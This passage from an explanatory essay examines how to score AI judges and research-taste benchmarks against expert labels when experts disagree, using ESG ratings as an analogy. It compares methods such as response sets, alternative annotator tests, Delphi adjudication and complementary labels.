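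A model could probably raise its score by giving novelty more weight, even if it learned nothing new about any proposal. That would make it a better judge only if the researchers were right to prefer novel proposals. The researchers may also have recognized importance that the models did not detect, in which case the models have something to learn from them.

Showing the models examples of the researchers' past judgements had mixed effects. Kimi K3's score rose from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on simple rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked. Baig and colleagues didn't consider this good research judgement and left the examples out of the main test, even though they had raised Kimi K3's score.

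The comparison between models and people is also uneven, because the researchers discussed the proposals and the models didn't. Giving a reasoning model more time to think could be a fair substitute for discussion, since it can consider both sides of an argument before it answers. Fable 5's improvement with extra reasoning supports this, but most of the other models gained little.

In TASTE, when a strongly confident researcher scored proposals from different questions at least two points apart, other researchers agreed 59% of the time before discussion and 79% afterwards. The 59% figure is about the same as Fable 5's score, although it comes from a different set of pairs. So TASTE shows that models predict the gold labels less well than researchers do after discussing the proposals, but it doesn't show that models are worse than a researcher working alone.

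### Does filtering leave only the easy cases?

The main objection to TASTE is that its filters remove the cases that are hardest to judge. After discussion, researchers made 353 comparisons between proposals that answered the same question. They were strongly confident in only 65 of these, and only 19 of those also had a gap of two points. A benchmark built this way tests whether a model can recognise a clear winner, but a research manager needs more help with proposals that are close in quality or that experts value for different reasons.

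Filtering can also raise agreement without making any expert more accurate. If ratings follow a bell curve, two ESG agencies whose ratings correlate at 0.54 agree about 68% of the time on which of two random companies is better. Agreement rises to about 82% if we keep only pairs of companies that the first agency rates two standard deviations apart. For pairs half a standard deviation apart, it is about 59%. An experimenter could report any of these figures for the same two agencies by choosing different pairs.

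Baig and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that human judgement is the only ground truth available for the tasks that are hardest to check. The ground truth is unclear when people disagree, so the team filters for cases where people agree. Without the filters, most of the labels would have predicted another researcher's view little better than chance, and a model's score against them would have meant very little.

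This is a good defence of the benchmark as a minimum standard. A model that can't identify a clear winner is unlikely to judge close cases reliably, so the low scores are informative even though the test is selective. A high score would be less informative, because a model could learn to spot badly flawed proposals and still judge the rest poorly.

The filters also left in some contested cases, because they select for one researcher's confidence rather than for agreement among researchers. According to Baig and colleagues, most of the other researchers' comparisons supported the gold label on 63 of the 92 pairs and opposed it on 16. The other 13 pairs were evenly split or had no usable comparison. Fable 5 matched the gold label on 64% of the 63 supported pairs and 56% of the 16 opposed pairs.

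On these figures, Fable 5's score hardly depends on the choice of answer key, unlike in the hypothetical ESG trial with raters A and B. On the 79 pairs where the other researchers had a majority view, Fable 5 matched the gold label on about 49 (62%) and the majority view on about 47 (59%). But the two keys give the same answer for 63 of those pairs, which left little room for the scores to differ. The pairs that Baig and colleagues filtered out would be a much harder test of whether the choice of key matters.

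### Agreement in other expert-labelled benchmarks

Experts also disagree when they judge more ordinary work. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations to compare work by AI models with work by people, without telling them which was which. The professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, so it predicted a professional's opinion nearly as well as another professional's opinion did.

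That result might justify using the automated grader to save money, but it doesn't show that the grader is accurate, because the grader and the professionals may share a weakness, such as favouring attractive formatting. The 66% also isn't directly comparable with Fable 5's 60% on TASTE, because the professionals could call two pieces of work equally good and the cases weren't selected for strong confidence.

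*HealthBench* (2025), by Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, divides the judgement into smaller parts. Physicians wrote criteria for good answers in 5,000 health conversations and assigned points to each criterion. A language model then judges whether an answer meets each one. Arora and colleagues checked the model against physicians on criteria that several physicians had endorsed. The model matched the physicians' judgements better than the average physician did in five of the seven areas they tested.

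This check mostly concerns measurement. It shows that the model is about as good as a physician at judging whether an answer meets a criterion, such as telling someone with chest pain to seek emergency care. It doesn't show whether another physician would have written the same criteria or given them the same points. Those choices correspond to scope and weight in an ESG rating, and physicians could disagree about them even when agreement on whether answers meet the criteria is high.

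For some research skills, developers can score models on results instead of expert labels. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. In each of eight tasks, the model is given a fixed research problem and decides which experiments to run, a separate AI agent writes the code, and the score depends on how good the final result is. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score.

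So models appear to trail experts when the answer key is an expert's opinion, and to beat them when it is an experimental result. Noise in the expert labels may partly explain this, but the two tests also measure different skills, and Baig and colleagues didn't test Opus 5.5. *TasteVal* gives the model its research problem, whereas the researchers in TASTE also had to judge whether a problem was worth solving. An experiment can show which of two methods gets a better result on a task, but someone still has to decide whether the task matters.

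## Ways to build a reference standard from disagreeing experts

Developers need something to score an AI system against even when no experiment can show which answer is right. Averaging the experts' ratings produces a number but hides whose priorities it reflects. Developers could instead set the rules in advance, accept several answers, let the experts confer, or ask them only which answers are wrong.

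### Fixing the topics and weights

Fixing the topics and weights leaves only measurement divergence. Cai and colleagues propose a procedure called SR-Delta that does this with a single agency's method:

1. Choose an existing method, such as MSCI's.
2. Collect the scores that the agency produced from its own data.
3. Build a separate, carefully documented dataset about the same company.
4. Apply the agency's method to the new dataset.
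5. Compare the two sets of scores and investigate the differences.

The new dataset has to be trustworthy for this to work. To measure that, Cai and colleagues adapt a formula for trust between people that dates from 2000. They call their version STRIDE, short for Sustainability Trust Rating and Integrity Data Equation. With equal weights, it is

trust score = σ((C + R + I − S) ÷ 4), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

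C is the credibility of the sources, and R is the reliability of the process that turns them into data. I is "intimacy", or how closely people and AI systems work together. S measures "self-served purpose", such as hidden assumptions or conflicts of interest. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The only case study is of Luxshare, an electronics manufacturer that MSCI rated BB. Its dataset scores 0.82 for C, 0.83 for R, 0.32 for I and 1.00 for S, so the formula gives σ(0.2425), or 0.56. Unlike the BB, the 0.56 describes the dataset rather than the company, so a company with a terrible record could have a very trustworthy dataset.

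The 0.56 isn't very informative about the dataset either, because the formula with equal weights can only give scores from 0.44 to 0.68 if all four components lie between 0 and 1. Some components also work strangely. The dataset gets full marks for one part of credibility because Luxshare's own report lists 18 awards. S is at its maximum because the researchers fully separated the roles of the people and AI systems involved. This should make a dataset more trustworthy, but the formula subtracts S, which lowers the score from 0.62 to 0.56. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method yet for setting the weights, and no threshold for a good score.

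The SR-Delta comparison is more useful, because it identifies particular scores to argue about.

| Topic | MSCI's score | Score from the new dataset | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of executive pay | −1.2 | No penalty | Luxshare disclosed total pay |
| Chemical safety | 6.1 | About 5 to 5.5 | Luxshare follows regulations but discloses no plan to phase out hazardous chemicals |

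Cai and colleagues estimate that the two changes together would raise Luxshare's score by 0.1 to 0.7. They add the changes up without weighting the topics.

Both disputes are about how to apply a rule to a company, and neither is clearly an error in the data. They would therefore remain even if everyone used MSCI's topics and weights. MSCI's pay rule calls for each executive's pay individually, with salary, pensions and other components listed separately. Cai and colleagues think the rule could also mean a total is enough, though the stricter reading fits its wording better. On chemical safety, they accept that Luxshare complies with the regulations but think MSCI gave it too much credit for that.

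The timing also makes the comparison less reliable. Luxshare held its BB rating from November 2023 to May 2024, but the new dataset comes from a report covering all of 2024. MSCI can't have read that report when it issued the rating. A fairer test would apply the method to documents available to MSCI at the time.

### Does expert annotation bring the problem back?

In the Luxshare study, three AI agents proposed a value for each of 527 metrics. An expert with more than five years' experience then annotated all 527, and those annotations became the reference for the rest of the analysis. Nobody checked whether a second expert would have given the same answers, so the procedure for evaluating a rater relies on one other rater's judgment.

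Still, the second rater has an easier job. Two experts might never agree on whether a company is well governed, but they can check whether it publishes its chief executive's salary. An experimenter could ask two people to annotate the same 100 metrics independently, then sort their disagreements by cause. The experimenter can correct any mistakes that came from misreading a page, and rewrite any rule the two interpreted differently before asking them to try again.

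Rewriting the rules has a drawback, because the easiest rules to agree on may not measure what matters most. Like the ESG agencies that Christensen and colleagues studied, two annotators will probably agree more about whether a company has a diversity policy than about whether the policy works. An experimenter who kept only the metrics with high agreement could end up with a test that reliably counts a company's policies but doesn't measure whether they work.

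### Should ratings themselves be standardised?

An experimenter can fix the topics and weights for one test without asking anyone else to adopt them. Cai and colleagues go further and aim to harmonise ratings through a universal framework for building benchmarks. They compare this to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that gave computer vision researchers a common test and helped the field advance quickly. But people mostly agree on whether a photograph shows a dog, and collecting more labels wouldn't make them agree on whether a company with low emissions and unsafe factories is sustainable.

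Cai and colleagues cite the Indian conglomerate Adani to show the harm that inconsistent ratings do. Its shares lost £100 billion in value after a critical report by the investment firm Hindenburg in 2023. That year, Sustainalytics had concerns about Adani's governance, while MSCI kept its A rating for one of the group's companies, Adani Green Energy. This is weak support for a common rating. A renewable energy company can be poorly governed and still do well overall, so both agencies could have been right. Investors who saw both ratings learned more than they would have from one.

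Berg, Jay and colleagues would standardise only what companies disclose, and leave agencies free to rate them differently. Disclosure rules can still affect what agencies prioritise. If a regulator requires companies to report their emissions but not their lobbying, emissions become cheaper to rate, and agencies may give lobbying less attention. But an agency that thinks lobbying matters can collect its own data, whereas a standard rating that excluded lobbying would give it no way to count it.

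The same division between facts and ratings would work well in a test of AI systems. The experimenter could use one answer key for facts, such as how much water a company used, and score overall ratings under several published sets of weights. If company X beats company Y on every topic, X has the higher rating whatever the weights are. A test limited to such pairs would avoid the dispute over weights but leave out the mixed records that are hardest to judge.

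### Accepting more than one answer

Instead of choosing a set of weights, an experimenter can allow a question to have several defensible answers. Developers usually check a language model judge by asking several people to rate the same items. They combine the ratings into one "gold label" per item, often by majority vote, and count how often the model matches it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can lead developers to choose the wrong model.

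An expert asked to answer yes or no to "Does this company manage water well?" has to pick one even if they think both answers are reasonable, and the data won't show that they would have accepted the other. Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking instead for a "response set", in which the expert ticks every answer they consider reasonable.

Two groups of ten experts could give identical answers when forced to choose, but very different response sets.

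| | Accept only yes | Accept only no | Accept either | Answers when forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Group 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 yes, 4 no |

In the second group, five of the eight experts who accept either answer happened to pick yes. The experts in the first group disagree with each other, while almost everyone in the second group thinks either answer is acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can work out the response sets from forced choices alone, unless the question has a separate option for each possible set, such as "maybe" for people who accept both yes and no.

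Experts and models may also differ in how they label unclear cases, where both yes and no seem reasonable. If experts tend to choose yes and a model tends to choose no, they will appear to disagree even though their assessments of the company are the same.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters using five language models and online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The lowest rating combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Some people who chose it might also have accepted "toxic", but the data don't show how many, so the researchers tried several assumptions. The table shows how often each of two of these models would make the same decision as the human raters about whether to block a comment.

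| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Sonnet 3.5 matched the majority vote best, so a developer using the standard check would choose it. That choice is right if the unknown share is 20% or less. At 30%, it gives 55% instead of 84%, which is about a third worse. Newer models could produce the same problem, because it comes from how the question was asked. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of the paper, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. In it, the standard check selected judges that were up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

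Letting raters answer "maybe" can also save money. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with enough answer options worked as well for choosing a judge as three ratings per item with too few.

### When two scoring rules disagree

Even when experts must pick one answer, an experimenter can record the share who gave each answer instead of only the majority vote. Using the shares can reverse the ranking of two AI systems. Suppose ten experts say whether each of two companies manages water well, and two systems predict the share who will say yes.

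| | Experts who say yes | System P's prediction | System Q's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 60% | 95% | 45% |
| Company 2 | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Matches with the majority vote | | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Average squared error | | 0.063 | 0.011 |

System P scores better on majority votes because both of its predictions are above 50%. System Q scores better on squared error because its prediction for the first company is closer to the experts' divided vote, although it falls on the wrong side of 50%.

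System P is better for a fund that will buy or reject each company by majority vote, and system Q is better for an overseer who wants to know which cases need a closer look. With only ten experts, a 60% share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so a real comparison would need many more companies.

Scoring against the full spread of experts' answers also rewards a system for predicting their mistakes. If four of ten experts say no because they read an outdated report, a system that predicts 60% yes scores better than one that read the new report and predicts 100%. Guerdan and colleagues separate errors from real differences of interpretation in their model, but they assume that every rater makes errors at the same rate, which is unlikely for ESG agencies. It would be safer to correct factual errors before asking the experts for their judgements.

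Response sets have a different weakness, which is that no system can fail if the experts accept every option. Experimenters should report how many options the experts usually accept, so that readers can judge how demanding the test is.

### Treating the model as one more expert

When experts disagree, a model that matches them 60% of the time may be doing badly or as well as anyone could. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the model with individual experts. It leaves out one expert at a time and tests whether the model or the omitted expert agrees better with the rest.

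Suppose three agencies give a company scores of 40, 60 and 80, and a model gives it 55. For numerical ratings, the test uses the root mean squared error, a kind of average distance from the remaining scores.

| Agency left out | Its distance from the other two | The model's distance from the other two | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that gave 40 | 31.6 | 18.0 | Model |
| The one that gave 60 | 20.0 | 20.6 | Agency |
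| The one that gave 80 | 31.6 | 11.2 | Model |

The experimenter repeats this for 50 to 100 companies and runs a statistical test for each agency. The test gives the model an allowance because a model is cheaper than an expert. Calderon and colleagues set this allowance at 20 percentage points for comparisons with experts, so the model can pass even if the expert does better somewhat more often. The model passes overall if it passes the test against at least half of the experts.

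Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Results also varied within tasks. On images of skin lesions, for example, the models passed on features involving colour but did poorly on shape. A model could similarly pass on ESG ratings as a whole but fail on labour practices.

Their test needs the same experts to rate every item, but Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They draw three human ratings for each item, replace one with the model's, and check how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, disagreement, which is one minus alpha, may rise by at most a tenth. The six ESG agencies have an alpha of 0.55, so their disagreement is 0.45, and a model would have to keep alpha above about 0.505.

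Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompting technique. One dataset of photographs had separate correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether passing reflected accuracy. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but people were right 94% of the time on this task.

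Neither test is designed to preserve minority views. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model for their test always gives the majority vote, or the mean if the ratings are numbers. In the example above, a model that gave 60 would do at least as well as every agency. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of raters with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did if the larger group dominated. If four agencies rated the risks to a company and two rated the harm it does, a model that judged harm perfectly could fail the test.

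Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group of raters. They did this with chatbot safety ratings from 13 demographic groups. Four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only one passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. The method needs at least three ratings per item in each group, so two agencies that rate harm would be too few. It also can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the raters.

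### Letting the experts confer

The methods so far leave the experts' answers as they are. Experts may also change their answers when they learn why others disagree. In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method to get the benefits of discussion without the social pressure of a meeting. It usually goes as follows:

1. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
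2. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons.
3. The experts revise their answers if they wish.
4. The process repeats until the answers stop changing much, and the coordinator reports the median.

Experts can end up agreeing more without becoming more accurate. Suppose a company emitted 100,000 tonnes of CO₂, and three analysts estimate 80,000, 100,000 and 150,000. Their average is 110,000. If the first two defer to the third and raise their estimates to 140,000 and 145,000, the range shrinks from 70,000 tonnes to 10,000, but the error in the average grows from 10,000 to 45,000.

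Sharing judgements has made groups more accurate in some experiments but not in others. In a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of separate judgements in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. But in an experiment that Jan Lorenz and colleagues published in 2011, people who saw each other's estimates of factual quantities moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group. Delphi's exchange of reasons may explain part of the difference, since an estimate without a reason gives people little to learn from.

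Both kinds of study used questions with known answers. For contested questions, researchers can measure only how much experts agree. In TASTE, for instance, discussion increased agreement between researchers in separate pairs, but only when those researchers were strongly confident.

Adjudication takes less of the experts' time because they discuss only the cases on which they first disagree. Medical researchers often use it to build answer keys. In 2018 Jonathan Krause and colleagues compared the majority vote of three eye specialists with the grades the same specialists reached after discussing their disagreements. The two differed most often because the majority had missed tiny bulges in the blood vessels. A specialist who saw the bulges could point them out to the others, so the discussion probably made the grades more accurate.

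Adjudicating only the cases on which experts disagree misses the errors they share. If two ESG rating agencies are each right 89% of the time about whether a company's chairperson and chief executive are different people, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 196 of 1,000 companies. An adjudicator can look up the answer for those, but nobody will review the 12 or so companies that both agencies get wrong. That number could be much higher if both agencies bought the same outdated list. The experimenter should therefore also check a random sample of the cases on which the agencies agree.

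Adjudication works less well when experts disagree over priorities. A panel can vote on whether emissions matter more than factory safety, but its decision mostly reflects who was on the panel. An experimenter could convene a second panel to see whether it reaches the same answer. Having each panel record why it changed a label would also help. The new label should replace the old one if someone found a missed fact, but if the panel merely compromised, the experimenter could keep both original answers as acceptable.

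### Asking what experts can rule out

Some questions need more knowledge than any one expert has. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. This judgement can be recorded as a complementary label, which marks an answer as wrong. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such labels.

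The method uses multiple-choice questions and one specialist for each option. For example, a question might ask whether a company's emissions fell mainly because of cleaner electricity, lower output, the sale of a factory or a new accounting rule. The experimenter picks one of the four specialists at random, perhaps the energy specialist, and asks only whether cleaner electricity was the main reason. If the specialist says yes, the question gets an ordinary label. If the specialist says no, it gets a complementary label, which only rules out cleaner electricity.

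Let K be the number of options and A the system's accuracy. When the system is right, its answer is never the one the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, it has given one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. The share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option is therefore

q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2) ÷ (K − 1)

Solving for A gives the estimator:

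A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If a system avoids the ruled-out option on 90% of questions with four options, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right one, so at this accuracy, matching the precision of 100 ordinary labels takes about 386 complementary ones. Yin and colleagues also show how to combine the two kinds of label, and use the resulting estimates to test and improve AI agents.

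The method works even when experts know only part of the answer, but it is sensitive to experts wrongly ruling out the right option. If they did this 10% of the time when asked about the right option, and made no other mistakes, a perfect system would appear only 90% accurate.

The formula also assumes that each question has only one correct option. That is reasonable for a question about the main cause of a fall in emissions, but not for an overall ESG rating. Suppose there are four grades, the middle two are both defensible, and the experts rule out either the top or the bottom grade for each question. A system that guesses at random would avoid the ruled-out grade on 75% of questions, so the formula would put its accuracy at 25%, even though half of its grades would be acceptable.

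If the experts also disagree about which grades to rule out, the estimate can be negative. With four options, this happens when q is below two thirds. A negative estimate in a large sample would be a sign that an assumption has failed, but a plausible estimate wouldn't show that the assumptions hold.

An experimenter could count how often a system gives a grade that every expert rules out, instead of estimating its accuracy. People with different priorities may agree that a company caught using forced labour doesn't deserve the top grade for its treatment of workers. A system that gives the company that grade has made a serious mistake, whichever lower grade is best. The experimenter could use this count to reject some bad systems without settling how much workers matter compared with emissions, but not to identify the best system.

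### What each method does about disagreement

An experimenter can combine these methods, using adjudication to correct the facts, a written rule to set which topics count, and response sets to record which overall grades the experts still find acceptable. The order matters because experts who give their response sets before adjudication may accept a grade only because of a factual mistake.

| Method | Scope divergence | Measurement divergence | Weight divergence |
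|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed topics and weights, as in SR-Delta | Removed by a choice that others may dispute | Exposed, but someone must still decide who is right | Removed by a choice that others may dispute |
| Response sets or the full spread of answers | Kept, unless the question fixes the topics | Kept, including factual errors | Kept |
| Alternative annotator tests | Larger group favoured | Model compared with experts, but shared errors missed | Larger group favoured |
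| Delphi and adjudication | Made explicit, then settled by agreement | Misreadings and missed facts often corrected | Made explicit, but possibly hidden again by compromise |
| Complementary labels | Not handled: the question must fix the topic | Partial knowledge tolerated, but not wrong rejections | Not handled, except for grades that every expert rules out |
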